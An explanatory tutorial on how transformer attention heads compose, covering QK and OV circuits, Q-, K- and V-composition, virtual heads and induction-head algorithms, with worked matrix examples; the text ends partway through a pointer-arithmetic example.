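# Teaching Q-, K- and V-composition with two-layer attention-only transformers, and moving to GPT-2 small

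## What do the four matrices of an attention head do?

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it outputs a probability for every possible next token. Training sets the numbers in the network's weight matrices but leaves no description of what they do. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work this out, much as a programmer might reverse-engineer a compiled program.

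Courses in the field often start with a two-layer attention-only transformer. This model comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), which studied transformers with zero, one and two layers. It showed that an analyst can work out much of what such a model does by multiplying its weight matrices together, without running it on any text. Students usually move on to GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) analyzed it using much the same notation. In both models the unit of analysis is the attention head, which has four weight matrices.

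### From token to prediction

GPT-2 small has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a width of 768, according to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*. A token enters as a one-hot column vector $t$, whose 50,257 entries are all zero except for a single 1. The embedding matrix $W_E$ has one column of 768 numbers per token, so the product $W_E t$ is the column for that token.

This vector is the first state of the residual stream, the running vector that the model keeps at each position. Every layer reads from the stream through a linear projection and adds its output back in. No layer overwrites the stream, but a later layer can cancel an earlier layer's output by adding its negative. In an attention-only transformer, the stream at any layer is exactly the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier heads (*Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only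 Transformers*, 2025). After the last layer, the unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns the 768 numbers into 50,257 logits, which are scores for each possible next token. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides each result by the sum of all the results, which yields probabilities.

GPT-2 small also has MLPs (multilayer perceptrons) and LayerNorm. An MLP processes each position separately. It multiplies the stream by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to the results and projects them back into the stream. LayerNorm rescales each layer's input from the stream by subtracting the average, dividing by the standard deviation and applying learned weights. Elhage and colleagues trained their models with LayerNorm but without MLPs, and they left LayerNorm and the bias terms out of their main equations.

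With no layers, the model's logits are $W_U W_E t$. These depend only on the current token, so the best the model can do is learn which tokens tend to follow which, for instance that "Obama" often follows "Barack". To use anything earlier in the text, it needs attention, the only operation in a transformer that moves information between positions.

### One head, written out

Call the position that receives information the destination, $i$, and a position that supplies it the source, $j$. A head first computes three short vectors from the residual stream, each with 64 entries in GPT-2 small:

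$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_j = W_K x_j, \qquad v_j = W_V x_j$$

These are the query, the key and the value. The dot product of query and key gives the attention score, and a softmax over all positions up to and including $i$ turns the scores into the attention pattern $A$, whose weights sum to 1 for each destination. Later positions get a weight of zero, since the model must not see the token it has to predict. The head then averages the values with those weights, and the fourth matrix, $W_O$, maps the average back to the full width:

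$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i^\top k_j}{\sqrt{64}}, \qquad A_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j(s_{ij}), \qquad h(x)_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j$$

Elhage and colleagues omit the division by $\sqrt{64}$, as the beginner's guide *Explaining the transformer circuits framework by example* points out. The omission doesn't change which tokens score highest, but it matters when rebuilding the real attention probabilities from the weights, because scores eight times too large give a far sharper pattern.

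Substituting the first line into the second makes the queries, keys and values disappear:

$$s_{ij} = \tfrac{1}{8}\, x_i^\top \left(W_Q^\top W_K\right) x_j, \qquad h(x)_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} \left(W_O W_V\right) x_j$$

The four matrices only ever act in two pairs. The QK matrix, $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$, sets how strongly one position attends to another. The OV matrix, $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$, sets what the head writes when it attends to a position. Models aren't run with these products because they are much slower to compute with, but they are better for analysis because the separate matrices are partly arbitrary. Multiplying $W_Q$ by any invertible 64 by 64 matrix $M$ and $W_K$ by the inverse transpose of $M$ can change every entry of both, but it leaves $W_{QK}$, and therefore every attention score, unchanged. A single row of $W_Q$ therefore means very little.

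An attention layer's output is the sum of its heads' separate outputs. Textbooks usually describe it differently, stacking the results of all the heads and multiplying the stack by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that the two descriptions are equivalent, because the large matrix can be cut into one block per head.

Most of their own models also had 12 heads of size 64, so one set of shapes serves for both:

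| Matrix | Shape | Role |
|---|---|---|
| $W_E$ | 768 × 50,257 | token to residual stream |
| $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ | 64 × 768 each | stream to query, key, value |
| $W_O$ | 768 × 64 | averaged values to stream |
| $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$ | 768 × 768, rank at most 64 | two stream vectors to a score |
| $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$ | 768 × 768, rank at most 64 | source's stream to what the head writes |
| $W_U$ | 50,257 × 768 | stream to logits |

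The notation above follows the convention of Elhage and colleagues, in which vectors are columns and a product of matrices acts from right to left. Much other writing, and most code, uses rows. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) puts the vector on the left and gives $W_Q$ and $W_K$ the shape 768 × 64, so $W_{QK}$ becomes $W_Q W_K^\top$. This is the same 768 × 768 matrix as before, because each factor is the transpose of its counterpart. The OV matrix, however, is transposed in the row convention. Wang and colleagues mix the two styles, with $W_Q W_K^\top$ for one product and $W_O W_V$ for the other. Since a square matrix and its transpose have the same shape, confusing them doesn't cause a shape error in code.

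### Why the products have rank at most 64

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions its outputs can span. A 768 by 768 matrix can have rank up to 768, but a head's products $W_{OV}$ and $W_{QK}$ have rank at most 64. To compute $W_{OV}x$, the head first reduces the 768 numbers in $x$ to the 64 numbers in $W_V x$. It then uses those 64 numbers as weights on the 64 columns of $W_O$. Every possible output is a mixture of the same 64 columns, so the outputs span at most 64 dimensions. At least 704 independent directions in the stream therefore have no effect on $W_{OV}x$. The same argument applies to $W_{QK}$, with $W_K$ in place of $W_V$ and $W_Q^\top$ in place of $W_O$.

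*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) states that the rank is at most the model's width divided by the number of heads per layer, which here is 768 / 12 = 64. A full 768 by 768 matrix has 589,824 entries, but the two factors that determine it have only 98,304 in total. *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* calls queries, keys and values "bottleneck" activations because each is a narrow stage between two wider ones.

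Because these matrices have low rank, each head takes its input from a small part of the stream and writes to a small part of it, so two heads can easily have no effect on each other. If one head writes to the part that a later head uses, the two compose, and the product of their matrices gives a way to detect this.

### Why the two matrices can be studied apart

Attention as a whole is not linear, because the stream determines both the values and the scores, and the scores pass through a softmax before they weight the values. Elhage and colleagues get around this with a thought experiment. They imagine running the model on a text, recording every head's attention pattern, and then running the model again with each head forced to use its recorded pattern. The weights $A_{ij}$ are now constants, so the head's output is a fixed weighted sum of terms $W_{OV}x_j$, which is linear in the $x_j$.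 With LayerNorm set aside, nothing else in an attention-only model is nonlinear, so under frozen patterns the logits are a linear function of the tokens, however many layers there are.

Treating the QK and OV parts separately makes a head easier to analyze. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) describes the QK part as bilinear, meaning linear in the destination vector when the source vector is fixed and vice versa, and the OV part as a linear map that applies once the attention pattern is known. Holding the patterns fixed leaves out part of the real model's behavior. If we swap one word in the text, the new logits reflect the change in the carried content but not the change in attention that would also occur in the real model.

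Usage of the term "QK circuit" varies. *Legible-by-Construction* (2026) calls the attention pattern itself the "QK circuit". It treats the pattern as already legible, because anyone can plot it, and the OV side as the opaque half. But a plotted pattern shows only where a head attended on one text, while $W_{QK}$ applies to every text and takes more work to read.

### From 768 dimensions to tokens

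The 768 directions of the residual stream have no names. Tokens do, and in a one-layer model both matrices connect directly to tokens. Writing $t_i$ for the one-hot vector at position $i$, the logits there are

$$W_U W_E\, t_i \;+\; \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\,\left(W_U W^h_{OV} W_E\right) t_j$$

and, positions aside, the scores behind $A^h$ come from $t_i^\top \left(W_E^\top W^h_{QK} W_E\right) t_j$. The two products in brackets are the head's OV circuit and QK circuit. Each is a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. In the QK circuit, the entry in row $b$ and column $a$ says how much a destination token $b$ favours a source token $a$. In the OV circuit, the entry in row $c$ and column $a$ says how much attending to $a$ raises the logit of $c$ as the next token.

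Together the two entries describe a skip-trigram, a pattern of the form "$a$ … $b\,c$" with any amount of text in the gap. Elhage and colleagues report the skip-trigram "Israel … K → nes" from their one-layer models. The source is "Israel", the destination is "K", and the predicted token is "nes", which continues the word "Knesset", the name of Israel's parliament. The two entries for this skip-trigram are row "K", column "Israel" in a head's QK circuit, and row "nes", column "Israel" in the same head's OV circuit. If both are large, a "K" that comes after a mention of Israel will tend to attend to that mention, and the head will then raise the logit of "nes".

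The OV entry does not depend on the destination token, which causes an odd kind of error. Suppose one head has learned both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Its QK circuit must give "keep" a high attention score from both "in" and "at", and its OV circuit must map "keep" to both "mind" and "bay". The head then inevitably makes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely too. Elhage and colleagues call these errors bugs and report that they often see them. The factored form is useful here because it directly explains errors that would be baffling from the model's outputs alone.

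The tables are hard to interpret. With 50,257 tokens, each has about 2.5 billion entries, although its rank is at most 64. QK entries also can't be compared between rows, because adding the same amount to every score for one destination leaves its softmax unchanged. Even within a row, a large entry does not guarantee attention. Suppose "keep" has a score of 4 and ten other tokens in the text have scores of 0. "Keep" then gets 85 per cent of the attention. If one of the ten rises to 6, the share of "keep" falls to 12 per cent, although its own score has not changed. A list of skip-trigrams is thus an approximation to a one-layer model, and its accuracy depends on the rest of the context. Elhage and colleagues compare their understanding of such a model to that of a giant linear regression, where the algorithm is no longer a mystery but is far too large to hold in one's head.

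*Explaining the transformer circuits framework by example* trains a model with one layer and one head to output the largest number in a short list of integers from 0 to 63, a vocabulary small enough to show the whole table for each circuit. The OV table has a bright diagonal, which means that the head copies, since attending to a number raises that number's own logit most. The QK table is unintelligible when computed from the token embeddings alone, because they omit position. When the position embeddings are added, the table clearly shows that larger numbers get higher scores. So the head attends to the largest number and copies it. Like this model, GPT-2 small adds position vectors to the residual stream at the start. The models of Elhage and colleagues add them only just before $W_Q$ and $W_K$, so the stream carries no position vectors.

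### Continuing a repeated sequence

Copying is also common in models of ordinary text. Elhage and colleagues count 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model as copying heads, by one summary measure based on the eigenvalues of the OV circuit. But what these heads copy is determined by a fixed rule, learned in training, about which tokens plausibly follow the current one. The rule does not depend on what followed the current token earlier in the same text.

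Given a sequence A B … A, a model with two attention layers can raise the probability of B. This is the induction behaviour, and it does not depend on A and B being a familiar pair. When Elhage and colleagues fed their two-layer model a string of random tokens repeated three times, certain heads still attended to the right places. One-layer models can imitate this only crudely and in special cases. For example, when the tokenizer splits "Ralph" into "R" and "alph", a head can attend from "R" back to an earlier unsplit " Ralph" and predict "alph". One-layer models have no general way to find the token that came after the earlier A, because the stream a first-layer head reads at the position of B contains B but no information about the token before it. Second-layer heads read a stream to which the first layer has already added its output.

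## How can one attention head feed another?

A second-layer head computes its query, key and value from the token embeddings plus the outputs of 12 first-layer heads, which can carry information from any earlier position. When a later head uses what an earlier head wrote, Elhage and colleagues call this composition. They distinguish Q-, K- and V-composition, depending on whether the earlier output enters the later head's query, key or value.

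### One substitution, three products

Let $x_i = W_E t_i$ be the embedding at position $i$, let $g$ be a first-layer head, and let $h$ be a second-layer head. The output of $g$ at position $i$ is

$$u^g_i = \sum_{j \le i} A^g_{ij}\, W^g_{OV}\, x_j$$

and the second layer receives $x_i + \sum_g u^g_i$. The matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ are linear, so they act on each term of this sum separately:

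$$\begin{aligned}
q^h_i &= W^h_Q x_i + \sum_g W^h_Q u^g_i \\
k^h_j &= W^h_K x_j + \sum_g W^h_K u^g_j \\
v^h_j &= W^h_V x_j + \sum_g W^h_V u^g_j
\end{aligned}$$

The first term on each line is what $h$ would compute in a model with no first layer. The sums on the query, key and value lines are Q-, K- and V-composition.

A head takes its query from the destination and its keys and values from the sources. Q-composition therefore uses what $g$ wrote at the destination, while K- and V-composition use what $g$ wrote at a source. Q- and K-composition change where the later head attends, and V-composition changes what it moves. *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* illustrates all three with the text "The Eiffel Tower is located in". At "in", an earlier component can register that "located" came just before, so the query there reflects the need for a place name (Q-composition).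 At "Tower", an earlier component can register that the token ends a proper noun, so the key there draws more attention from later positions (K-composition). If the stream at "Tower" carries the fact that the tower is in Paris, a later head can move that fact to "in" (V-composition).

Writing out $u^g$ in the scores and in the output of $h$ gives one product of weight matrices for each kind:

| Kind | Where $g$ wrote | Product | What it changes in $h$ |
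|---|---|---|---|
| Q-composition | destination | $W_{QK}^{h\top} W_{OV}^g$ | where it attends |
| K-composition | source | $W_{QK}^h W_{OV}^g$ | where it attends |
| V-composition | source | $W_{OV}^h W_{OV}^g$ | what it moves |

The first row has a transpose because the destination is on the left in the score, $x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j$. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) derives the same three products by the same substitution, also without LayerNorm and MLPs. It stores positions as columns, so the attention patterns in its formulas are on the right, transposed and in the opposite order.

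Every second-layer head composes with every first-layer head in a loose sense, because its input contains all their outputs. The term is fuzzy, according to the glossary, but in practice it means that the later head actually uses the earlier head's output. Because its matrices are low-rank, $h$ can ignore the output of $g$ or use it for only one purpose. The key and the value at a source position come from the same stream vector, but $W_K$ and $W_V$ can pick out different parts of it, so the output of $g$ may determine whether $h$ attends to a position without affecting what $h$ copies from it.

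### The 169 terms of an attention score

A second-layer score multiplies a query by a key, and both now contain first-layer outputs:

$$8\,s^h_{ij} = \Big(x_i + \sum_g u^g_i\Big)^{\top} W^h_{QK} \Big(x_j + \sum_{g'} u^{g'}_j\Big)$$

Each bracket has 13 terms (the embedding and 12 head outputs), so multiplying out gives 13 × 13 = 169 terms. The table sorts them into four groups. Its last column shows what each group could do in a text of the form A B … A C if the first-layer heads involved were previous-token heads and the matrices gave high scores to matching tokens.

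| Term | Number | What $h$ compares | Possible effect in A B … A C |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_i^\top W^h_{QK}\, x_j$ | 1 | destination token with source token | second A attends to first A |
| $u_i^{g\top} W^h_{QK}\, x_j$ | 12 | what $g$ brought to the destination with source token | C attends to first A |
| $x_i^\top W^h_{QK}\, u_j^{g'}$ | 12 | destination token with what $g'$ brought to the source | second A attends to B |
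| $u_i^{g\top} W^h_{QK}\, u_j^{g'}$ | 144 | what $g$ brought to the destination with what $g'$ brought to the source | C attends to B |

In the last row C attends to B because an A precedes both of them. Of the 144 terms, 12 have the same first-layer head supplying both sides, as in this row. Induction needs the case in the third row, where only the key has changed.

A first-layer head has only the first of these groups, so its content score for a pair of positions depends only on the two tokens there. A second-layer score can depend on every token up to the destination. Elhage and colleagues track this by writing each term as $A_q \otimes A_k \otimes W$. $A_q$ describes how information moved between positions on the query side, $A_k$ does the same for the key side, and $W$ is the matrix that compares the results. On a side with no first-layer head, the identity matrix replaces the attention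 pattern. Each term still has a token-by-token table, such as $W_E^\top W^h_{QK} W^g_{OV} W_E$ for K-composition with $g$, but turning an entry of that table into a score also requires knowing where $g$ attended.

Altering $g$'s output at one position changes the query and key at that position. The changed query affects one row of the score matrix, which determines how that position attends to all its sources. The changed key affects one column, which determines how that position and every later one attend to it.

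The terms add before the softmax exponentiates them, so their effects on the attention weights multiply. If one match adds 3 to a source's score, it raises that source's weight relative to the others by a factor of about 20. Two such matches raise it by a factor of about 400. One second-layer head can therefore strongly favour sources that meet two conditions at once, for instance that both the token and the one before it match. Adding the outputs of two separate heads, one for each condition, doesn't have this effect.

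The 169 terms don't include position. In the paper's models, the position vector is a 14th part on each side, so the full score has 196 terms. In a model like GPT-2 small, the position vector is already part of $x_i$, so the count stays at 169, but each $x_i$ mixes token and position.

### The logits, path by path

The logits of the two-layer model expand in much the same way. The final stream is the second layer's input plus the outputs of the second-layer heads, and multiplying by $W_U$ gives

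$$\begin{aligned}
\text{logits}_i ={}& W_U x_i \;+\; \sum_g W_U u^g_i \;+\; \sum_h \sum_{k \le i} A^h_{ik}\, W_U W^h_{OV}\, x_k \\
&+\; \sum_h \sum_g \sum_{k \le i} A^h_{ik}\, W_U W^h_{OV}\, u^g_k
\end{aligned}$$

Every term is a path from tokens to logits. One path, $W_U x_i$, passes through no head, 24 pass through a single head (12 in each layer), and 144 pass through two, one for each pair of a first-layer head with a second-layer head. The total is again 169, but the two factors of 13 now come from the two layers, each of which a path can either skip or pass through by one of 12 heads, rather than from the query and key sides of the score, which both draw on the first layer. Elhage and colleagues point out that skipping a layer could be treated as passing through an imaginary "identity head", which attends only to its own position and copies everything unchanged. They keep the residual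 stream as a separate term because it has different properties from a real head.

*An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability* (2024) describes the first layer's contribution as a "perturbation" of the original input. It compares the expansion to perturbation theory, which physicists use to approximate a hard problem by adding a series of corrections to an easy one. Unlike perturbation theory, this expansion is exact, ends after 169 terms, and doesn't require the corrections to be small. Elhage and colleagues note in their 2021 paper that Dong and colleagues had already derived the same path structure while studying what self-attention networks can express.

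Neither Q- nor K-composition appears as a term in the logits, because the expansion takes the patterns $A^h$ as given and these kinds of composition affect the patterns themselves. A second-layer head is just one more source of skip-trigrams only if the 168 composed terms in its score are negligible. A student might miss this because the head's single-head term, $A^h$ followed by $W_U W^h_{OV} W_E$, has the same form as a term from a one-layer model. A full account of the model therefore needs an expansion of the logits and another of the scores of each second-layer head.

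### Why V-composition makes a new head

Take one of the 144 two-head paths and leave off $W_U$. Head $g$ moves information from position $j$ to position $k$, and $h$ moves it on from $k$ to $i$. Attention weights are numbers that multiply whole vectors, while the OV matrices act inside each vector, so the weights and the matrices can be collected separately:

$$\sum_{k} A^h_{ik}\, W^h_{OV} \sum_{j} A^g_{kj}\, W^g_{OV}\, x_j \;=\; \sum_{j} \left(A^h A^g\right)_{ij} \left(W^h_{OV} W^g_{OV}\right) x_j$$

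The right-hand side has the form of a single attention head, with attention pattern $A^h A^g$ and OV matrix $W^h_{OV} W^g_{OV}$. Elhage and colleagues call this a virtual attention head. As in a real head, the attention weights for each destination sum to 1, because each row of $A^h$ and $A^g$ does, and no weight falls on a later position, because neither head attends to later positions. Its OV matrix has rank at most 64, like a real head's.

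Previous-token heads give a simple example. According to the glossary, a typical one might put 0.8 of its attention on the previous token and 0.2 on the current one. If both layers have such a head, the virtual head they form puts 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of its attention two tokens back, 0.32 one token back and 0.04 on the current token. Most of its attention therefore goes to a position that neither real head attends to. Patterns based on meaning can combine too. In an example from Elhage and colleagues, composition could let a model attend to the subject of the previous clause.

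Nothing similar works for Q- and K-composition. In a K-composition term, $g$ brings information from some position $n$ to the source $j$, and the result is one number added to the score between $i$ and $j$. The term moves nothing from $n$ to $i$. If $h$ attends to $j$, it applies $W^h_{OV}$ to the stream at $j$, which need not include anything that came from $n$. A single head acting on the embeddings could not reproduce this either, since the embedding at $j$ contains no information about the token at $n$. The softmax also combines all 169 terms for one source with those for every other source, so the effect of one term on the attention pattern depends on the rest.

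Freezing the attention patterns separates V-composition from Q- and K-composition. If an analyst deletes the output of $g$ but keeps every second-layer pattern as it was, the logits lose the contributions of $g$'s direct path and its 12 virtual heads. This test does not detect any effect $g$ had on where second-layer heads attend.

Virtual heads are numerous because the number of pairs of heads grows with the square of the number of layers and the number of triples with the cube, while the number of real heads grows only in proportion. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which form 9,504 pairs in different layers and 380,160 triples in three different layers. Elhage and colleagues suggest that virtual heads may be useful for small jobs, such as finding out whether a text is in the past tense or the first person. A real head has its own attention pattern and 64 dimensions for copying, which is a lot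 of capacity for such a job. They speculate that virtual heads matter more in large models, though they found them fairly unimportant in their two-layer model.

However, a model has less freedom than these counts suggest. The 144 virtual heads of a two-layer model share 24 attention patterns and 24 OV matrices. Training can't adjust one virtual head's pattern without changing a real head, which also changes the other virtual heads that include it.

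### Building a virtual head by hand

In 2021 the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's series of web articles on interpretability, published exercises to accompany the paper. Readers write down individual weights to check that they understand the mechanism down to single parameters. In the first exercise, they build a virtual head that attends two tokens back.

The model's residual stream has 16 dimensions, numbered 0 to 15, and its queries, keys and values each have 4. Head 1 is in the first layer and head 2 is in the second, and both attend entirely to the previous token. Head 1 must copy dimensions 0–3 of the previous token into dimensions 8–11. Head 2 must copy three more dimensions of the previous token and one dimension of the token before that. Many answers are correct, and the one below assumes that the embedding fills dimensions 0–7 and leaves 8–15 empty.

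For head 1, with $I$ as the 4 × 4 identity matrix and $0$ as a 4 × 4 block of zeros:

$$W_V^1 = \begin{pmatrix} I & 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_O^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 0 \\ I \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Head 2 takes dimensions 4, 5 and 6, which head 1 has not touched, and dimension 8, which head 1 has filled. It writes to dimensions 12–15:

$$W_V^2 = \left(\begin{array}{cccc|cccc|cccc|cccc}
0&0&0&0&1&0&0&0&0&0&0&0&0&0&0&0\\
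0&0&0&0&0&1&0&0&0&0&0&0&0&0&0&0\\
0&0&0&0&0&0&1&0&0&0&0&0&0&0&0&0\\
0&0&0&0&0&0&0&0&1&0&0&0&0&0&0&0
\end{array}\right), \qquad
W_O^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 0 \\ 0 \\ I \end{pmatrix}$$

To see the heads at work, let three consecutive tokens have embeddings $a$, $b$ and $c$, and follow the stream at the position of $c$:

| Dimensions | Before layer 1 | After layer 1 | After layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
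| 0–7 | $c_0$ to $c_7$ | $c_0$ to $c_7$ | $c_0$ to $c_7$ |
| 8–11 | empty | $b_0$ to $b_3$ | $b_0$ to $b_3$ |
| 12–14 | empty | empty | $b_4$ to $b_6$ |
| 15 | empty | empty | $a_0$ |

In the first layer, head 1 copies the number $a_0$ from dimension 0 at the position of $a$ to dimension 8 at the position of $b$. In the second layer, head 2 copies it from there to dimension 15 at the position of $c$.

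The same result follows from the weights alone. Let $E_{r,c}$ be the 16 × 16 matrix whose only non-zero entry is a 1 in row $r$ and column $c$, which copies dimension $c$ into dimension $r$. The two OV matrices are

$$\begin{aligned}
W_{OV}^1 &= E_{8,0} + E_{9,1} + E_{10,2} + E_{11,3} \\
W_{OV}^2 &= E_{12,4} + E_{13,5} + E_{14,6} + E_{15,8}
\end{aligned}$$

The product $E_{r,c}E_{s,d}$ equals $E_{r,d}$ if $c = s$ and zero otherwise. Of the 16 products in $W_{OV}^2 W_{OV}^1$, only $E_{15,8}E_{8,0}$ is nonzero, so the virtual head's OV matrix is $E_{15,0}$, which copies dimension 0 into dimension 15. The two attention patterns multiply to give a shift of two positions, so the virtual head copies from two tokens back.

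The exercise compares this with the one-token copy, $W_{OV}^2 + W_{OV}^1$, and notes that 7/8 of the two heads' capacity goes to one task and 1/8 to the other. The total capacity is eight dimensions, because each head has four value dimensions. The sum also contains eight 1s, but only seven of them copy information from the previous token. The eighth, $E_{15,8}$, would copy dimension 8 of the previous token's embedding, which is empty here, so it contributes only through the virtual head.

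The two-token copy takes no capacity from head 1, since $b_0$ is still available in dimension 8 as information about the previous token. The copy uses one of head 2's four dimensions. If head 2 took two of its inputs from dimensions 8–11, the split would be 6/8 and 2/8, and with all four it would be half and half. A head dedicated to looking two tokens back would instead use all four of its dimensions for that purpose.

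Another question in the set is how to use $W_V^2 W_O^1$ to tell whether the second head uses the first, and what the product's singular values mean. Singular values are the factors by which a matrix scales each of a particular set of perpendicular input directions. Here the product is a 4 × 4 matrix with a single 1 in its bottom-left corner and zeros elsewhere, so its singular values are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and exactly one channel connects the heads. In a trained model, the number of non-zero singular values is more meaningful than their sizes, because doubling $W_V^2$ and halving $W_O^2$ doubles every singular value without changing either head's output.

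The exercise starts from the observation that small transformers often have several previous-token heads but none that looks two tokens back. Elhage and colleagues suggest that virtual heads may already supply any useful information from that token. Farrell's *The previous token head and the "look-back-two" head* reports an exception. In the two-layer attention-only model that comes with TransformerLens, an interpretability library, one first-layer head attends most strongly two tokens back, even though the same layer also has a previous-token head. With position embeddings as the only input, the head gave about 0.59 of its attention to that token, 0.28 to the previous one and 0.10 to the one three back. Adding token embeddings spread its attention out further.

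In the hand-built model, the three kinds of composition differ in which of head 2's matrices reads dimensions 8–11. After the first layer, these dimensions hold part of the preceding token at every position. Head 2 uses them for V-composition only because $W_V^2$ has a 1 in column 8. If $W_Q^2$ read them instead, and $W_K^2$ read dimensions 0–3, head 2 could attend to earlier copies of the token before the current one. If $W_K^2$ read dimensions 8–11 and $W_Q^2$ read dimensions 0–3, it could attend to positions that follow an earlier copy of the current token.

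## How do two heads continue a repeated sequence?

GPT-2 also continues repeated sequences. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues point out in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) that it assigns a much higher probability to "athan" after "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N" than after "N" alone.

The head that continues a repeated sequence is called an induction head. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines it by two behaviours on a repeated string of random tokens. It attends to the tokens that followed earlier copies of the current token, and it raises the logit of whatever token it attends to. The definition doesn't specify how the head finds those tokens. Researchers have described two algorithms, and both need an earlier head, whose output feeds into the induction head's keys in one algorithm and its queries in the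 other.

### Recording the previous token

The first algorithm uses K-composition. A previous-token head in the first layer copies each token into the residual stream at the next position, so every position has a record of the token before it. The induction head compares the current token with these records. When one matches, its position comes right after an earlier copy of the current token, and the head copies the token at that position.

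Take the sequence A B C A and a residual stream of six numbers. Three token slots show which token is at the position, and three previous-token slots start out empty. After the first layer, the induction head at the second A gives a score of 5 to any source whose record matches A and 0 to every other source:

| Position | Token | Token slots (A, B, C) | Previous-token slots (A, B, C) | Score from position 4 | Attention |
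|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.7% |
| 2 | B | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 5 | 98.0% |
| 3 | C | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 0.7% |
| 4 | A | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 0.7% |

The attention to B is $e^5/(e^5+3) = 148.4/151.4$, or about 98 per cent. B's identity does not affect this score, because the head's keys come from the record of A at position 2. The head's values come from the token slots at that position, which hold B.

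With the token slots first and the previous-token slots second, these matrices do the work. $I$ is the 3 × 3 identity, and the 5 already includes the usual division of scores by the square root of the head size:

$$W_V^1 = \begin{pmatrix} I & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W_O^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ I \end{pmatrix}, \quad W_Q^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 5I & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W_K^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & I \end{pmatrix}$$

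The K-composition product is then

$$W_{QK}^2 W_{OV}^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 5I \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ I & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 5I & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The top-left block of the K-composition product is a token-by-token table with 5 on the diagonal, so a source position gets a high score when the token just before it matches the destination token. The products for Q- and V-composition are zero because the induction head's queries and values don't read from the previous-token slots.

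The induction head's OV circuit, $W_U W_{OV}^2 W_E$, has to raise each token's own logit. If this circuit is the identity, the head adds 0.98 to B's logit, 0.013 to A's and 0.007 to C's. A trained head would multiply these amounts by some factor greater than 1.

The previous-token head's QK matrix ignores tokens and compares positions. Suppose each position $n$ has a vector $p_n$ made of a cosine and a sine, and let $R$ be the matrix that rotates it by the angle $\alpha$:

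$$p_n = \begin{pmatrix}\cos \alpha n\\ \sin \alpha n\end{pmatrix}, \qquad R = \begin{pmatrix}\cos\alpha & -\sin\alpha\\ \sin\alpha & \cos\alpha\end{pmatrix}, \qquad R\,p_n = p_{n+1}$$

With $\beta R$ as the QK matrix, the score is $\beta\, p_i^\top R\, p_j = \beta\cos(\alpha(i-j-1))$, which is highest when $j = i-1$.

Trained models don't have separate slots, and *Birth of a Transformer* (2023) instead describes the same mechanism with vectors. The previous-token head turns the embedding $w_E(a)$ of a token $a$ into a new vector, $w_1(a) = W_O^1 W_V^1 w_E(a)$, so that the next position can hold both its own token and the previous one without mixing them up. The induction head's QK matrix must give a high score to the pair $w_E(a)$ and $w_1(a)$ for every token $a$. Its OV matrix must turn $w_E(b)$ into a vector that the unembedding maps to $b$.

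### What the small example leaves out

The table shows an empty record at position 1, which a real head could not produce. Attention weights sum to 1 and position 1 can only attend to itself, so the head would record A as its own predecessor. The first A and B would then both score 5, and B would get only about half the attention. Adding a start token that matches nothing solves this, because the first A then records the start token as its predecessor and B gets 97 per cent of the attention. Elhage and colleagues also put a start token at the beginning of their texts, and their induction heads attend to it when they find no match.

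Real previous-token heads also spread their attention. With the earlier split of 0.8 on the previous token and 0.2 on the current one, the score at B falls to 4, and both copies of A now score 1 because their records include some of A itself. B's share drops from 97 to 88 per cent. The length of the text matters even more. With 1,000 positions and a single match, a score of 5 would give B only 13 per cent, and B would need a score of about 10.8 to reach 98 per cent.

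Matching a single token is also ambiguous. In X A B … Y A C … X A, both B and C follow an A, so they get equal scores, even though the X before the final A makes B the more likely continuation. Elhage and colleagues report that some two-layer models have a first-layer head that attends a bit further back than the previous token. They presume that this lets an induction head match more of the context, by comparing the token before the current one with the token two positions before the source. B would then match on both X and A, while C would match only on A.

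### Pointer arithmetic

The second algorithm uses Q-composition and moves a position instead of a token. A duplicate-token head attends to an earlier copy of the current token and fetches that copy's position. The induction head shifts this position forward by one and attends there. This is like incrementing a pointer in programming, where adding one to a stored memory address gives the address of the next item.

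To run it on A B C A, give each position three token slots, four position slots with a 1 for its own position, and four pointer slots that start out empty. The duplicate-token head adds 5 to a source's score if the tokens match. It also subtracts 5 from the score of its own position, since it would otherwise find itself. At the second A, its scores are:

| Source | Same token | Same position | Score | Attention |
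|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (A) | +5 | 0 | 5 | 98.0% |
| 2 (B) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.7% |
| 3 (C) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.7% |
| 4 (A) | +5 | −5 | 0 | 0.7% |

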